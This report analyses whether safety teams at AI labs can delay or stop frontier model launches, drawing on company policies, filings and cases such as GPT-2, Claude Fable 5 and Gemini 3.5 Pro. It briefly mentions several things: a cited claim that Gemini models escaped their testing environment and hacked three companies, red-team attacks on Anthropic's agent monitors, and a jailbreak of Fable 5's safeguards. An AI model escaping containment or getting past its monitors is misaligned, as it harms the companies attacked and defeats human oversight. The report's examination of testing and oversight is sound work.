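# Checking whether AI lab safety teams can delay model launches, or ever have

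## How a frontier model reaches the public, and who can stop it

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The companies that build them employ safety teams to test new models for danger and advise on their release. Some of these companies say that such checks can hold a model back, and in the autumn of 2026 two of them said they had done so. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic paused the general release (availability to the public or to any paying customer) of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

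Whether outsiders can find out if a safety team really has the power to delay a launch depends largely on the stage at which the company would have to stop, because they cannot see most of a model's life cycle.

### From training to launch

The first very expensive stage is pre-training, in which developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound until it has a broad base of knowledge. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. A company can delay the start or stop a run partway. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025 by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, gives a safety argument for stopping at this stage and not later. A finished model is a file that somebody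 can steal, and refusing to launch it does not prevent the theft.

Almost nobody outside a lab would notice if it postponed the start of a training run. A cloud company that rents out the chips might see them put to other work, but it would have to guess why. When Anthropic moved its next pre-training run from November to January, *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the commentary blog Tech Trenches, objected that no outsider had seen the original date and that none would see the day on which training began. The objection holds for everyone except, perhaps, embedded evaluators, who might be able to look at the schedule. These are outside testers with some of the access that employees have, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with them.

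After pre-training, developers refine the raw model in a second round of training called post-training. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the training software rewards outputs the developers want and penalises those they don't. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until the results satisfy them. A safety team can greatly influence this stage without leaving a trace. If its testers find that a model gives usable advice on making a weapon, the company can simply train it more, and outsiders can't distinguish three extra weeks of training from three weeks that were planned from the start.

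During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. Suppose a company sends outside testers a checkpoint from 1 March, continues training, and launches the version from 22 March. The testers will have examined a different model from the one customers use. How far their findings apply to the launched model depends on what the company did in those three weeks, which the testers may not know.

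By this time the company's staff may be using the model every day. Use by a company's own people and systems is called internal deployment, and it can begin long before launch. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) are most concerned with what they call privileged tasks, such as AI research, engineering, producing training data and testing other models. They cite Anthropic's statement that its staff used Mythos, one of its most capable models, widely during the later stages of the model's development. OpenAI has likewise said that its researchers used Codex, its coding tool, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. So a company can truthfully say it has not launched a model that is already helping to build the next one.

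The company can still stop a model at this stage. It can close the model to some employees, bar it from some tasks, or impose a wait. Anthropic, for example, has said it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models. Outsiders see very little of this. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) compares the situation with medicine, where a drug company must give the US regulator its trial protocols before testing begins and results as testing continues. The public receives nothing comparable when an AI company uses a model internally. Regulators receive a little more. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and submit summaries every quarter, although Charnock and colleagues point out that the law does not specify exactly what a company should disclose about the deployments themselves.

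METR advised companies to test for dangerous abilities, at a minimum, before widespread internal use. By that standard, even a strict check just before launch comes late.

A company can release a model in stages instead of to everyone at once. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists several ways to do this, including gradual release and gated access, in which the company chooses who may use the model. Under gated access, the company can refuse to add partners and can cut off existing ones. These partners are often the first outsiders with firsthand knowledge of the model, and they know the date they got access. However, they may have signed confidentiality agreements, and they will seldom know the public release date the company had planned. At this stage, "held back" may mean only that fewer people have the model.

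Sometimes a company tells the public about a model it has not released, so outsiders at least know the model exists. Anthropic did this with Mythos, publishing detailed test scores and reporting a large jump in the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

General release is the only stage with a date that anyone can check. It is also the last chance to stop a model whose weights, the numbers that make it work, the company offers for download, because nobody can recall them afterwards. A company can still withdraw a model that it runs only on its own servers. A launch that does not happen is harder to observe, because outsiders have no planned date to check against unless somebody had named one.

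When developers launch a model, they commonly publish a system card (some companies say "model card") describing its abilities, risks, tests and safeguards. One OpenAI card described the company's mini and nano models as smaller and faster variants of its flagship, and Charnock and colleagues note that knowing a model's family helps outsiders infer what safety training it probably had. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights a passage from Amodei's September 2026 essay in which he says that Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Some regulatory frameworks, particularly European ones, also call on developers to give their reasons for going ahead with a release. A reader may learn from this why a model was released, but a card can be complete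 by every ordinary standard without explaining why the release came in June rather than March.

### Who takes part in the decision

Many developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies for what should happen if tests find something dangerous. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold of dangerous ability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. One such threshold is giving a novice meaningful help towards making a known biological or chemical weapon. Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of them had set conditions for halting deployment, and eight had set conditions for halting development. Three of the nine, Amazon, Naver and xAI, had set no conditions for halting development. Companies revise these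 policies, so the counts may have changed.

Someone has to judge whether a condition for halting a launch has been met. Generally, the safety team runs or commissions the tests and makes a recommendation. Executives then decide, considering the recommendation alongside the sales forecast and what they know of their rivals' plans. This lets the team influence the decision, but a veto would let it stop a launch over the objections of the people who want it. Companies differ in how close they come to granting a veto, and an outsider who hears that the safety team "signed off" on a model still doesn't know whether the team could have refused.

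In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic tells investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot guarantee it will correctly identify the abilities it ought to restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also acknowledges new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. For a safety team, this lack of time may matter more than any rule about who approves a launch, because a team with the power to veto a release could still have no findings to justify a veto.

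The board of directors, which sits above the executives, may review a release beforehand or hear of it afterwards, and can normally replace the chief executive. Some boards are more independent than others. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and who generally choose the majority of its directors. It also describes a single share, controlled by the founders, that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary stockholder matters. The blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Even on the most generous reading, choosing directors gives the trustees no direct say over launch dates.

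Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models, such as METR, Apollo Research (a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI) and the UK government's AI Security Institute. They work with whatever access the developer grants, and their role is to report, but their findings can still lead to changes in a product. David Rein, a member of METR's staff, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. British and American government testers, given non-public versions of the filters that Anthropic and OpenAI put around their models, found ways to get past them, and the companies used the results to strengthen the filters. In Charnock and colleagues' account, neither case involved a delayed launch. Outside testing can be effective without delaying a launch, so the lack of a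 delay is poor evidence that nobody was checking.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei proposes a law letting regulators block a model's commercial release, as well as its internal training or deployment, if they judge the risk unacceptable.

### Why a company might exaggerate its caution, or hide it

A company gains from looking careful. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom came because of some responsible practice for which the company was known. He asks each of them to tell the firms they turned down, and says those firms almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media, and concludes that competition can push companies towards safety. It may, but the same mechanism rewards a reputation for restraint, which a company can acquire more easily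 than it can practise restraint. The evidence firms get this way is also weak. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the dynamic but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will name whichever practice they think it wants to hear about.

Developers also want to assure policymakers that they are managing catastrophic risks, and a story about a model held back does that better than a description of their procedures. Critics have long suspected that companies talk about danger to advertise their products or to invite rules that favor those already in the lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype and "regulatory capture". Companies may also be tempted to mention safety when a model is late because of a bug or a shortage of chips, since they lose little by doing so.

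Labs also have ordinary reasons to keep quiet about delays. Charnock and colleagues observe that details about unreleased models could reveal a new pre-training run to competitors well before release, or show how a company divides its computing power. A rival that learned of a two-month pause would know how long it had to catch up. Announcing a delay also invites questions about what the tests found. Some secrecy has a decent justification, too. METR, which generally wants more openness, grants that keeping a model's existence or abilities secret gives some protection against theft.

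Amodei writes of "costly delays", although investors are usually thought of as a reason to hide delays, since a model that is not on sale earns nothing. He also says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a good part of its commercial lead for its mission. Yet thezvi finds that the company's share filing plays down its willingness to accept real costs for safety. If both are right, Anthropic described the same trait differently to different audiences, which is roughly the complaint in the Tech Trenches post. According to that post, the October 2026 filing listed a delay to pre-training among the risks to the business, and the November essay presented what the post's author takes to be the same delay as an act of safety leadership.

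It is unclear whether the delay hurt Anthropic with shareholders. The stock rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy it that day, and the blogger says he cannot separate the two effects. He does accept that something changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk in a way that an essay on the chief executive's website does not.

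## What a claim of a safety delay asserts, and how evidence bears on it

Anthropic's filing and its chief executive's essay are both about a pre-training run that the company moved from November to January. Even if both are accurate, they don't establish whether Anthropic's safety team can stop a launch.

The claims that a safety team can delay a launch and that it delayed a particular launch sound similar but assert different things. The first is about what would happen if the team objected, and it can be true of a team that has never had cause to object. The second is about a specific past event, which would have left traces such as changed schedules and emails complaining about the delay, even if no outsider ever sees them.

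A team may have the power to delay launches without ever having used it. A past delay also doesn't prove that the team has this power. A chief executive might take the team's advice to delay when no rival is about to launch, but ignore the same advice when one is. The delay would be real, but it would show only that the team can persuade. To show that it has a veto, the team would need to have prevailed over people who still wanted to launch.

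### The four parts of "did delay"

A company that says its safety team delayed a launch asserts four things:

1. The date: the company had planned to launch on a particular day, or at least in a particular month.
2. The slip: the launch missed that date, or the company cancelled it.
3. The reason: safety findings caused the slip.
4. The decision: the safety team's judgement settled the matter, and without it the launch would have gone ahead.

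Any one of these can be false while the other three hold. A company might drop a model on its safety team's advice without ever having set a launch date. A team might reject a model that engineers then fix in time for the planned launch. A company might hold back a model because its safety team reported that it was bad at arithmetic, in which case the team decided the matter but safety was not the reason. Or the team might object to a real danger when the launch would have slipped anyway, because the data centre that was going to run the model was a month behind.

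A safety finding can be that testing is incomplete. If the team tells the executives that it has not finished testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, that is a safety reason to wait, even if the team has found no danger.

If a launch date was announced publicly, it is easy to check whether the launch was delayed. Showing that safety was the reason is harder, though published test results can support it. Showing that the safety team's objection decided the matter is hardest, because that depends on what executives would have done if the team had kept quiet. Often only the people involved in the decision have a good idea of that, and they may disagree.

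### Other events that people call delays

Companies and reporters use "delay", "pause" and "hold back" for several kinds of events that don't meet every part of the test. For example, a training pause such as Anthropic's may delay the launch by the full length of the pause, by less if the company then uses more chips for the run, or not at all if something else was already holding up the launch.

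A restricted release can also look like a delay. Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that Mythos was too powerful for the public and gave it to roughly 50 vetted cybersecurity partners, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI*. Nine weeks later it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. The Next Web treats Fable as the same model as Mythos. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, a newsletter from a research and advocacy organisation, distinguishes the two more carefully. It reports that Anthropic described Fable as having abilities similar to those of the April model, and that the company kept Mythos 5, a version without the strict safeguards, for a small number of trusted organisations. To call the nine weeks a delay, one has to decide whether a model with new safeguards is the same product, and know when Anthropic had meant to sell Mythos to the public.

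Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a shorter wait of thirteen days. Google announced it on 30 September, gave it first to selected cybersecurity partners and named no date for the public, according to The Business Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays*. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that everyone could use it. Google may have planned the wait, or the partners may have found something that needed fixing. Google was also taking part in a voluntary government scheme for early access to models. An executive order from June calls for companies to hand over new models 30 days before general release, as Center for AI Safety reports, so some waiting may now be routine.

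A safety team can also change a model's safeguards without changing its launch date. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company also set its classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch for dangerous requests, to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless, accepting that this would frustrate users. Safety staff clearly shaped what customers got, but it is unclear whether they changed the launch date, because Anthropic does not say when it had originally planned to launch.

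Launches also stop because a government orders it or because the product is not good enough. An outsider can learn little about the safety team from either kind of stop, although both can look like caution.

### GPT-2, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Pro

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but declined to release it. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use the model for misleading news articles, impersonation and spam. It called the decision an experiment and published a much smaller version instead. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. According to OpenAI's report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the gaps between versions allowed time to analyse risks and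 benefits as the models grew.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 and its decision to withhold the full model on the same day, so there was no earlier launch date to measure a delay against. Researchers at the time often published a model along with the paper describing it, so on a generous reading the full GPT-2 came about nine months late. The evidence that safety was the reason is reasonably good, though OpenAI was forecasting misuse, not responding to a failed test. The evidence that a safety team imposed the delay is much weaker. The people who signed the announcement included Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever, who had helped build the model, as well as Jack Clark and Miles Brundage, who worked on policy, and nothing in it suggests that the builders wanted to launch and were stopped.

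The case is still useful because OpenAI said in advance what might change its plan. In August it planned to release the full model within a few months, but said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the version it had just released, could alter that plan. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute then reported a fairly worrying result, showing that extremist groups could fine-tune GPT-2, meaning train it further on chosen texts, to produce propaganda for four ideologies. Cornell researchers had a more reassuring result. Readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 they gave the next size down. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and released the full model.

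OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages for safety reasons, but this is hardly evidence of a veto. The model may have passed a fair test, or it may be that no likely finding would have stopped its release. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had already built their own copies, so withholding the model protected less and less. In November, the company explained that it had kept to its original plan partly to give other researchers an example of a complete staged release.

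Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and switched it off three days later. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, the company received a US government order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It could not reliably check nationality on the spot, so it shut both models off for everyone.

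Anthropic later said the order came after the government learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable's safeguards and have it identify software flaws. The Next Web instead traces the order to a technique someone posted on X on 10 June. Anthropic says several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the one working exploit. It trained a new classifier anyway, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

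This was a withdrawal, since the model had already launched. The government's worry about cyberattacks was a safety reason of a kind. Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was, and wrote that a narrow jailbreak, meaning a way round the safeguards that unlocks only a little, did not justify recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users. The Center for AI Safety fairly points out that Anthropic had itself judged the version without safeguards too risky for the public, so an easy way round them could reasonably alarm a government. Whoever was right, the decision was not the safety team's, because Anthropic's own process had cleared the model and the order came from outside.

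The suspension is well documented, however. Anthropic gave the minute the order arrived. A US official confirmed the order, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, and Fortune (2026) reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed its relaxation. The company and the government disagreed about whether the order was justified, which makes their agreement that it happened more convincing. Internal refusals rarely have such independent confirmation, because everybody involved works for the same company.

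Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro is a better fit on the date and the slip, because Google itself disclosed both a planned date and a cancellation, which companies seldom do. In May, chief executive Sundar Pichai told Google's developer conference that the model would arrive in June, Reuters reported. It didn't, and on 30 September a spokesperson confirmed that Google no longer planned to release it, according to The Business Times.

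The reported reason was poor performance. Google changed the model's training data in late June to improve its coding, but Bloomberg described the results as "disappointing", as quoted in 9to5Google's *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance* (2026). Google also discarded candidates because they improved too little on Flash, its line of smaller and cheaper models, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Shao's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). Half a dozen current and former employees described low morale as a contributing cause, according to Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026).

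These accounts rely on unnamed people and don't rule out a safety concern, but one seems unlikely. Google was under pressure to explain itself, with Meta's AI chief posting "gemini who?", and a safety explanation would have been convenient. By the end of September, Google could also have pointed to a recent news story to support one. According to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*, the Wall Street Journal had reported that month that Gemini models had escaped their testing environment and hacked three companies.

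If Pichai had never mentioned June, Google could have said later that it had held a model back until it was ready, and many readers would have taken that for prudence. After missing one public date, Google gave none when it announced Argon. Other companies could also stop naming dates, and outsiders would then lose the part of the claim that they can most easily check.

### Two invented cases

Suppose a company plans to launch on 1 May. On 10 April the head of product sees alarming early test results and moves the launch to June. The safety team was going to object but had not yet written its recommendation. There was a planned date, the launch slipped, and the reason was safety, but the delay was not the team's decision, because the launch moved before the team gave its judgement. The team deserves some credit because its tests produced the results, but the episode is better evidence about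 the head of product than about the team's power. It suggests a veto only if she moved the launch because she knew the team would refuse, rather than because she cared about the danger.

Suppose a company postpones a model launch because of a chip shortage, and its safety team objects to the launch two days later. The company then announces that it has postponed the model and that its safety team had serious concerns. Both statements are true, but readers will almost certainly conclude, wrongly, that the concerns caused the delay.

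In the other invented case, the safety team never objects because staff foresee a refusal, which can happen in two ways. At one company, engineers know that the safety team will refuse any model that gives usable help with a pathogen, so they remove the dangerous material from the training data and test every week. By launch, the safety team has no reason to object. At another company, the safety staff have stopped objecting because the chief executive has overruled every objection for three years. From outside, the companies look the same, with no objections and no missed dates. Neither safety team "did delay" anything, and the test gives the right answer for both, but only the first team can delay a launch. To tell the companies apart, somebody would need to see test results from during training or ask the engineers what they were afraid of.

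### How far a piece of evidence should move an outsider

Outsiders usually can't determine directly whether a safety team vetoed a launch, so they have to rely on evidence that makes a veto more or less probable. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind, however dramatic it is. As evidence about Anthropic's safety team, the order against Fable 5 has a ratio close to 1. The cancellation of Gemini 3.5 Pro does too, because a company will shelve a disappointing model whether or not its safety team has any power.

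Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the safety team has a real veto at 40 of 100 similar companies. An outsider looking at one of these companies starts with a 40% chance that its team has a veto.

The company now announces a safety delay. Suppose that 60% of companies with a veto announce one in a given year, while the rest either had no model that failed or kept quiet. Suppose that 30% of companies without a veto also announce one, because a cautious executive stepped in or because the company wanted a respectable excuse for a late model. Then 24 companies with a veto (60% of 40) and 18 without one (30% of 60) announce a delay. Of these 42, 24 have a veto, which is about 57%. The announcement is twice as probable with a veto as without, so its likelihood ratio is 2, and it raises the outsider's estimate that the company has a veto from 40% to 57%.

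Next, an independent auditor examines the company's files and reports that on a particular day the safety team refused a launch that executives wanted. Suppose that this happens at 50% of the announcing companies that have a veto, and at 5% of those that don't, where the auditor has misread the documents or somebody has staged the refusal. That leaves 12 of the 24 companies with a veto and about one (0.9) of the 18 without. The chance of a real veto is now 12 out of 12.9, or about 93%. The auditor's report has a ratio of 10, which makes it much stronger evidence than the announcement.

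Under the same assumptions, a company that announces no delay in a given year has about a 28% chance of having a veto. Of the companies with a veto, 40% announce no delay that year, which is 16 companies. Of those without one, 70% announce none, which is 42 companies. So 16 of the 58 companies that announce no delay have a veto. If an announced delay is evidence of a veto, the absence of an announcement must be at least slight evidence against one.

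People will disagree about where to start. The table applies the same ratios to three starting points.

| Chance of a real veto at the start | After an announced delay | After an auditor also confirms a refusal | After a year with no announced delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 69% | 6% |
| 40% | 57% | 93% | 28% |
| 70% | 82% | 98% | 57% |

A sceptic and a believer who both see the auditor's confirmation end up much closer to agreement, which doesn't happen if they see only the announcement.

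The result depends on the percentages, most of all the 5% rate of false confirmations. If the company picked the auditor and chose which files to show, the auditor might falsely confirm a veto at 20% of the companies that lack one. The ratio would then fall from 10 to 2.5, and the outsider would end up about 77% confident. An outsider can also easily count the same evidence twice. Ten newspapers repeating one company's announcement add nothing after the first, because they would all have printed it whether or not it was true.

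### The delays nobody hears about

Silence is informative in that example because the example assumes that companies with a veto announce a delay in most years. Real companies choose which delays to announce, and outsiders don't know how often they keep quiet. This creates a selection problem, because the announced delays may differ a great deal from the unannounced ones.

A company's safety team could refuse five launches over three years, and the company could mention none of them to avoid alerting its rivals. A competitor could have one launch slip because of a software bug and call it a safety delay. Counting announcements would make the competitor look more careful.

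If a company never discusses its schedules, its silence is only weak evidence that its safety team can't delay a launch. Suppose such a company would announce no delays in 95% of years if the team had a veto, and in 98% of years if it didn't. A year without an announcement would then lower an outsider's estimate of the probability that the team has a veto from 40% to about 39%. A working veto may leave no public trace at all, because the better engineers understand that the team will refuse an unsafe model, the more likely they are to fix the model first, leaving the team nothing to refuse.

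This defence is true, but it could be made for any record. A long run of launches with no change at all is still evidence, because engineers can't foresee everything. Sooner or later a model should surprise its testers late in the process, and then something visible ought to happen. The company might move the date, make some customers wait, or remove a feature or add a filter and explain why.

Suppose, again only for illustration, that a company with a real veto makes a visible change of this kind in 10% of its launches, and a company without one in 2%. The chance of seeing no change in 20 launches is then about 12% with a veto and 67% without. An outsider who began with a 40% belief that the company has a real veto should lower it to about 11%. A defender can answer that late surprises are rarer in a well-run company, perhaps 3% of launches. In that case, the same 20 launches should lower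 the outsider's belief only to about 35%. The disagreement is therefore about how often a careful company finds a problem late enough to cause a visible change.

The Fable 5 episode suggests that pre-launch testing misses problems fairly often. According to Anthropic, the company, the US and British governments and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards before the launch. Within three days of the launch, the government knew of a technique that bypassed them. Anthropic considers the bypass minor and may be right, but people who test that hard and still miss something are unlikely to foresee every problem in twenty consecutive models.

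The reply does need a run of launches with no change at all, which is more demanding than a run with no delays. Fable 5 would break such a run, because Anthropic launched it with much stricter filters than before. The run also has to consist of models that a safety team might plausibly refuse. An outsider would learn more from four flagship launches than from the four Flash models Google released between May and early September 2026, since a small model that trails its rivals gives testers less to worry about. Even so, Shao reports that the latest of the four, Gemini 3.8 Flash, came with a cybersecurity version that Google restricted to governments, infrastructure operators and other approved organisations.

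## Company policies that give someone power to stop a release

Twelve developers have published safety frameworks, but these seldom make clear whether a safety team can stop a launch. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined all twelve and found that it was generally unclear who had the final decision or a veto. OpenAI's rules are clearer than most, and they give the decision to executives.

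### OpenAI's advisory group

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff run automated tests on each frontier model before launch and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. The group decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or needs deeper testing, for example by human experts. If it has crossed one, the group receives a report on the planned safeguards and judges whether they reduce the risk enough. The group can then recommend the launch, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones or a more limited release. OpenAI wants these proposals to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

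None of these outcomes is binding. The recommendations go to OpenAI's leadership, which can "approve or reject" them. Leaders may also decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", meaning it can't delay a launch by dragging out the discussion. Because the group can only advise, its finding that safeguards are inadequate doesn't by itself hold up a launch.

When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the group has the final say. It can therefore insist on reviewing a launch that executives consider too minor to review, but it can't stop the launch afterwards. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the executives' decisions and could presumably intervene, but launches don't normally go to it for approval.

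Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive material. For major launches, OpenAI commits to publishing its test results and its reasons for going ahead, though it may shorten or redact them. It doesn't list the group's recommendation among the things it will publish. If leaders overruled the group, employees could find out by asking, but the public might not find out.

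Overruling the group would not necessarily break OpenAI's promises either. Its rule for models at the "High" threshold requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and leaders who reject the group's advice can say they judge the safeguards sufficient.

OpenAI has since described a process that sounds stricter. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, says a model must pass one safety review before moving from research to internal deployment and another before public release. But it also says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, whereas under the 2025 framework the group receives a report on every covered model. The difference could be loose wording in a blog post, or the group could have lost part of its role. OpenAI told reporters in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to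 rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally had something closer to an automatic stop. In the September 2023 version, the company committed to pause training, delay launches or both whenever its ability to build more powerful models outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures they required. On paper, safety staff only needed to show that the safeguards weren't ready to trigger this commitment.

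Anthropic weakened the pledge well before dropping it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of the developers' frameworks and found the first weakening in October 2024. From then on, if Anthropic could not immediately put the required safeguards in place, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could approve quicker or simpler measures that gave the same level of assurance. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's own account of the revision.

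If the 2024 wording required both executives to agree, the officer could have blocked a workaround by refusing to approve it. That would have been a real but narrow veto, and it would matter less once Anthropic removed the pause that the workaround avoided.

In the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic still promised to pause training if a model in training turned out to be as capable as one that needed stronger security, and not to resume until that security was in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Anthropic now commits to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" only while it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to match it. The commitment lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

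The company said it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments that are difficult but still achievable", and that the industry would have to address some risks together. It therefore separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for everyone. It also committed to publishing regular reports on the risks of its models.

Defenders of the change argue that protecting a model against the best state-backed hackers could take years, and that if one company stops for that long while its rivals carry on, the world may be little safer. They also argue that a strict rule can distort the tests meant to trigger it. If a bad result would force the company to stop indefinitely, everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the model falls just short of the threshold. Staff may report danger more honestly when the consequences are milder.

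Critics object that a promise that ends when rivals catch up will end just when the temptation to launch is greatest. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it is still ahead. Other companies could take the rewrite as permission to drop their own promises, and regulators could conclude that developers don't mean to follow the standards they recommend. Defenders accept part of this last point but think it helps the case for regulation, because a company that admits it can't keep the risk low alone gives governments true and useful information.

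The defenders may be right that Anthropic would not have kept the old pledge under pressure. Anthropic softened it in the first major revision of the policy, which supports them. But under the 2023 wording, outsiders could have called it a breach if Anthropic had trained or launched a model without the required safeguards. Under the 2026 wording, they could not if Anthropic no longer believed it was well ahead.

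Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026 and published a marked-up copy each time. Zhu checked every commitment in the first of these revisions and found that 56 of the 61 were unchanged, four were weaker and one was new.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind used to name three councils that could approve its plans for dealing with a dangerous model. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework replaced them with the "appropriate governance function". The same people may still decide, but outsiders can no longer tell from the framework who they are. DeepMind also removed a number from its threshold for dangerous help with AI research. The threshold had been progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, with a doubling as an example, and it now refers only to "historical rates". Google announced at the time that it had "sharpened" its definitions.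 The next revision, in April 2026, mostly strengthened the framework instead, with ten commitments made stronger and six weaker by Zhu's count.

Meta changed its rule for models at its high-risk threshold from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and said so in its changelog. The change may be smaller than it looks, because the old rule also told staff to reduce the risk to a moderate level, so a model with good enough safeguards could presumably have launched under either version. The new rule still bars an external launch unless Meta has "strong additional evidence" that the safeguards would withstand attack.

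xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave up a rule that outsiders could have checked. Until June 2026 it would deploy a system only if the system was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. That was an undemanding standard, but anyone who could run the test might have caught the company missing it. xAI now decides whether each risk is "acceptable" after allowing a margin of safety. Zhu found no public explanation of this or any of xAI's three earlier revisions.

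| Company and policy | Who decides | Operative words | What can let a risky model through |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Leadership, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Leadership can "approve or reject these recommendations" | Leaders judge the safeguards sufficient, or a rival has released a comparable model with weaker ones |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0 (February 2026; version 3.4 followed in July) | The 2024 version named the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer for interim measures | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed" | Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
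| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 (September 2025; version 3.1 followed in April 2026) | An unnamed body | "appropriate governance function" | The model adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2 (April 2026) | The release rule refers only to "we" | "we will not deploy the model externally unless we have strong additional evidence" | Meta has evidence that the safeguards withstand attack |
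| xAI, frontier AI framework (June 2026) | The acceptance rule refers only to xAI | xAI determines whether risks "are acceptable" | xAI judges the risks acceptable |

### What happens when a rival takes more risk

OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical abilities (Critical is OpenAI's top threshold) and weaker protection. It must first rigorously confirm this and judge that relaxing them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, and that it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". The report is accurate but leaves out the conditions. Experts were split over the changes, and several praised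 OpenAI for publishing them voluntarily.

A rival's conduct can also affect the outcome less visibly. When the advisory group judges whether the safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", among other factors. OpenAI doesn't make the same promise of a public announcement for this ordinary part of the review.

DeepMind introduced a similar consideration in September 2025, when it allowed its decisions to take into account how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models. Anthropic's 2026 exception is broader in one way, because its commitment to delay ends once it loses its lead, even if the rival that caught up is being careful and has released nothing dangerous.

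Such clauses are reasonable in one respect, because withholding a model may prevent little harm if people can already get the same dangerous help from another company's. But the new model may reach more people, cost less, or fail in ways that the existing one doesn't. Stelling and colleagues warn that if several companies measure their risks against one another's, standards could fall across the industry. OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than its rival would slow such a decline but not prevent it, because the rival could then relax its own safeguards again.

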